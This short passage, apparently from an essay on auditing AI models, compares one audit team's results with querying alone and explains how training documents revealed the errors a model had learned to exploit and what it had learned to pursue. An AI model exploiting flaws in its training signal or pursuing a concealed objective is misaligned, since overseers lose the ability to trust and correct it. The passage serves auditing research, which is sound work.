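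One team's failure is weak evidence about what querying alone can achieve, particularly since the teams also differed in their members and methods. Their task also differed from identifying a route, because they were looking for what the model had learned to pursue, not the algorithm used to train it. The training data were especially helpful because they included documents describing the errors the model exploited. A company's dataset of thumbs ratings would contain no such description, so an auditor would also need the training code or logs to see how the company had used the ratings.
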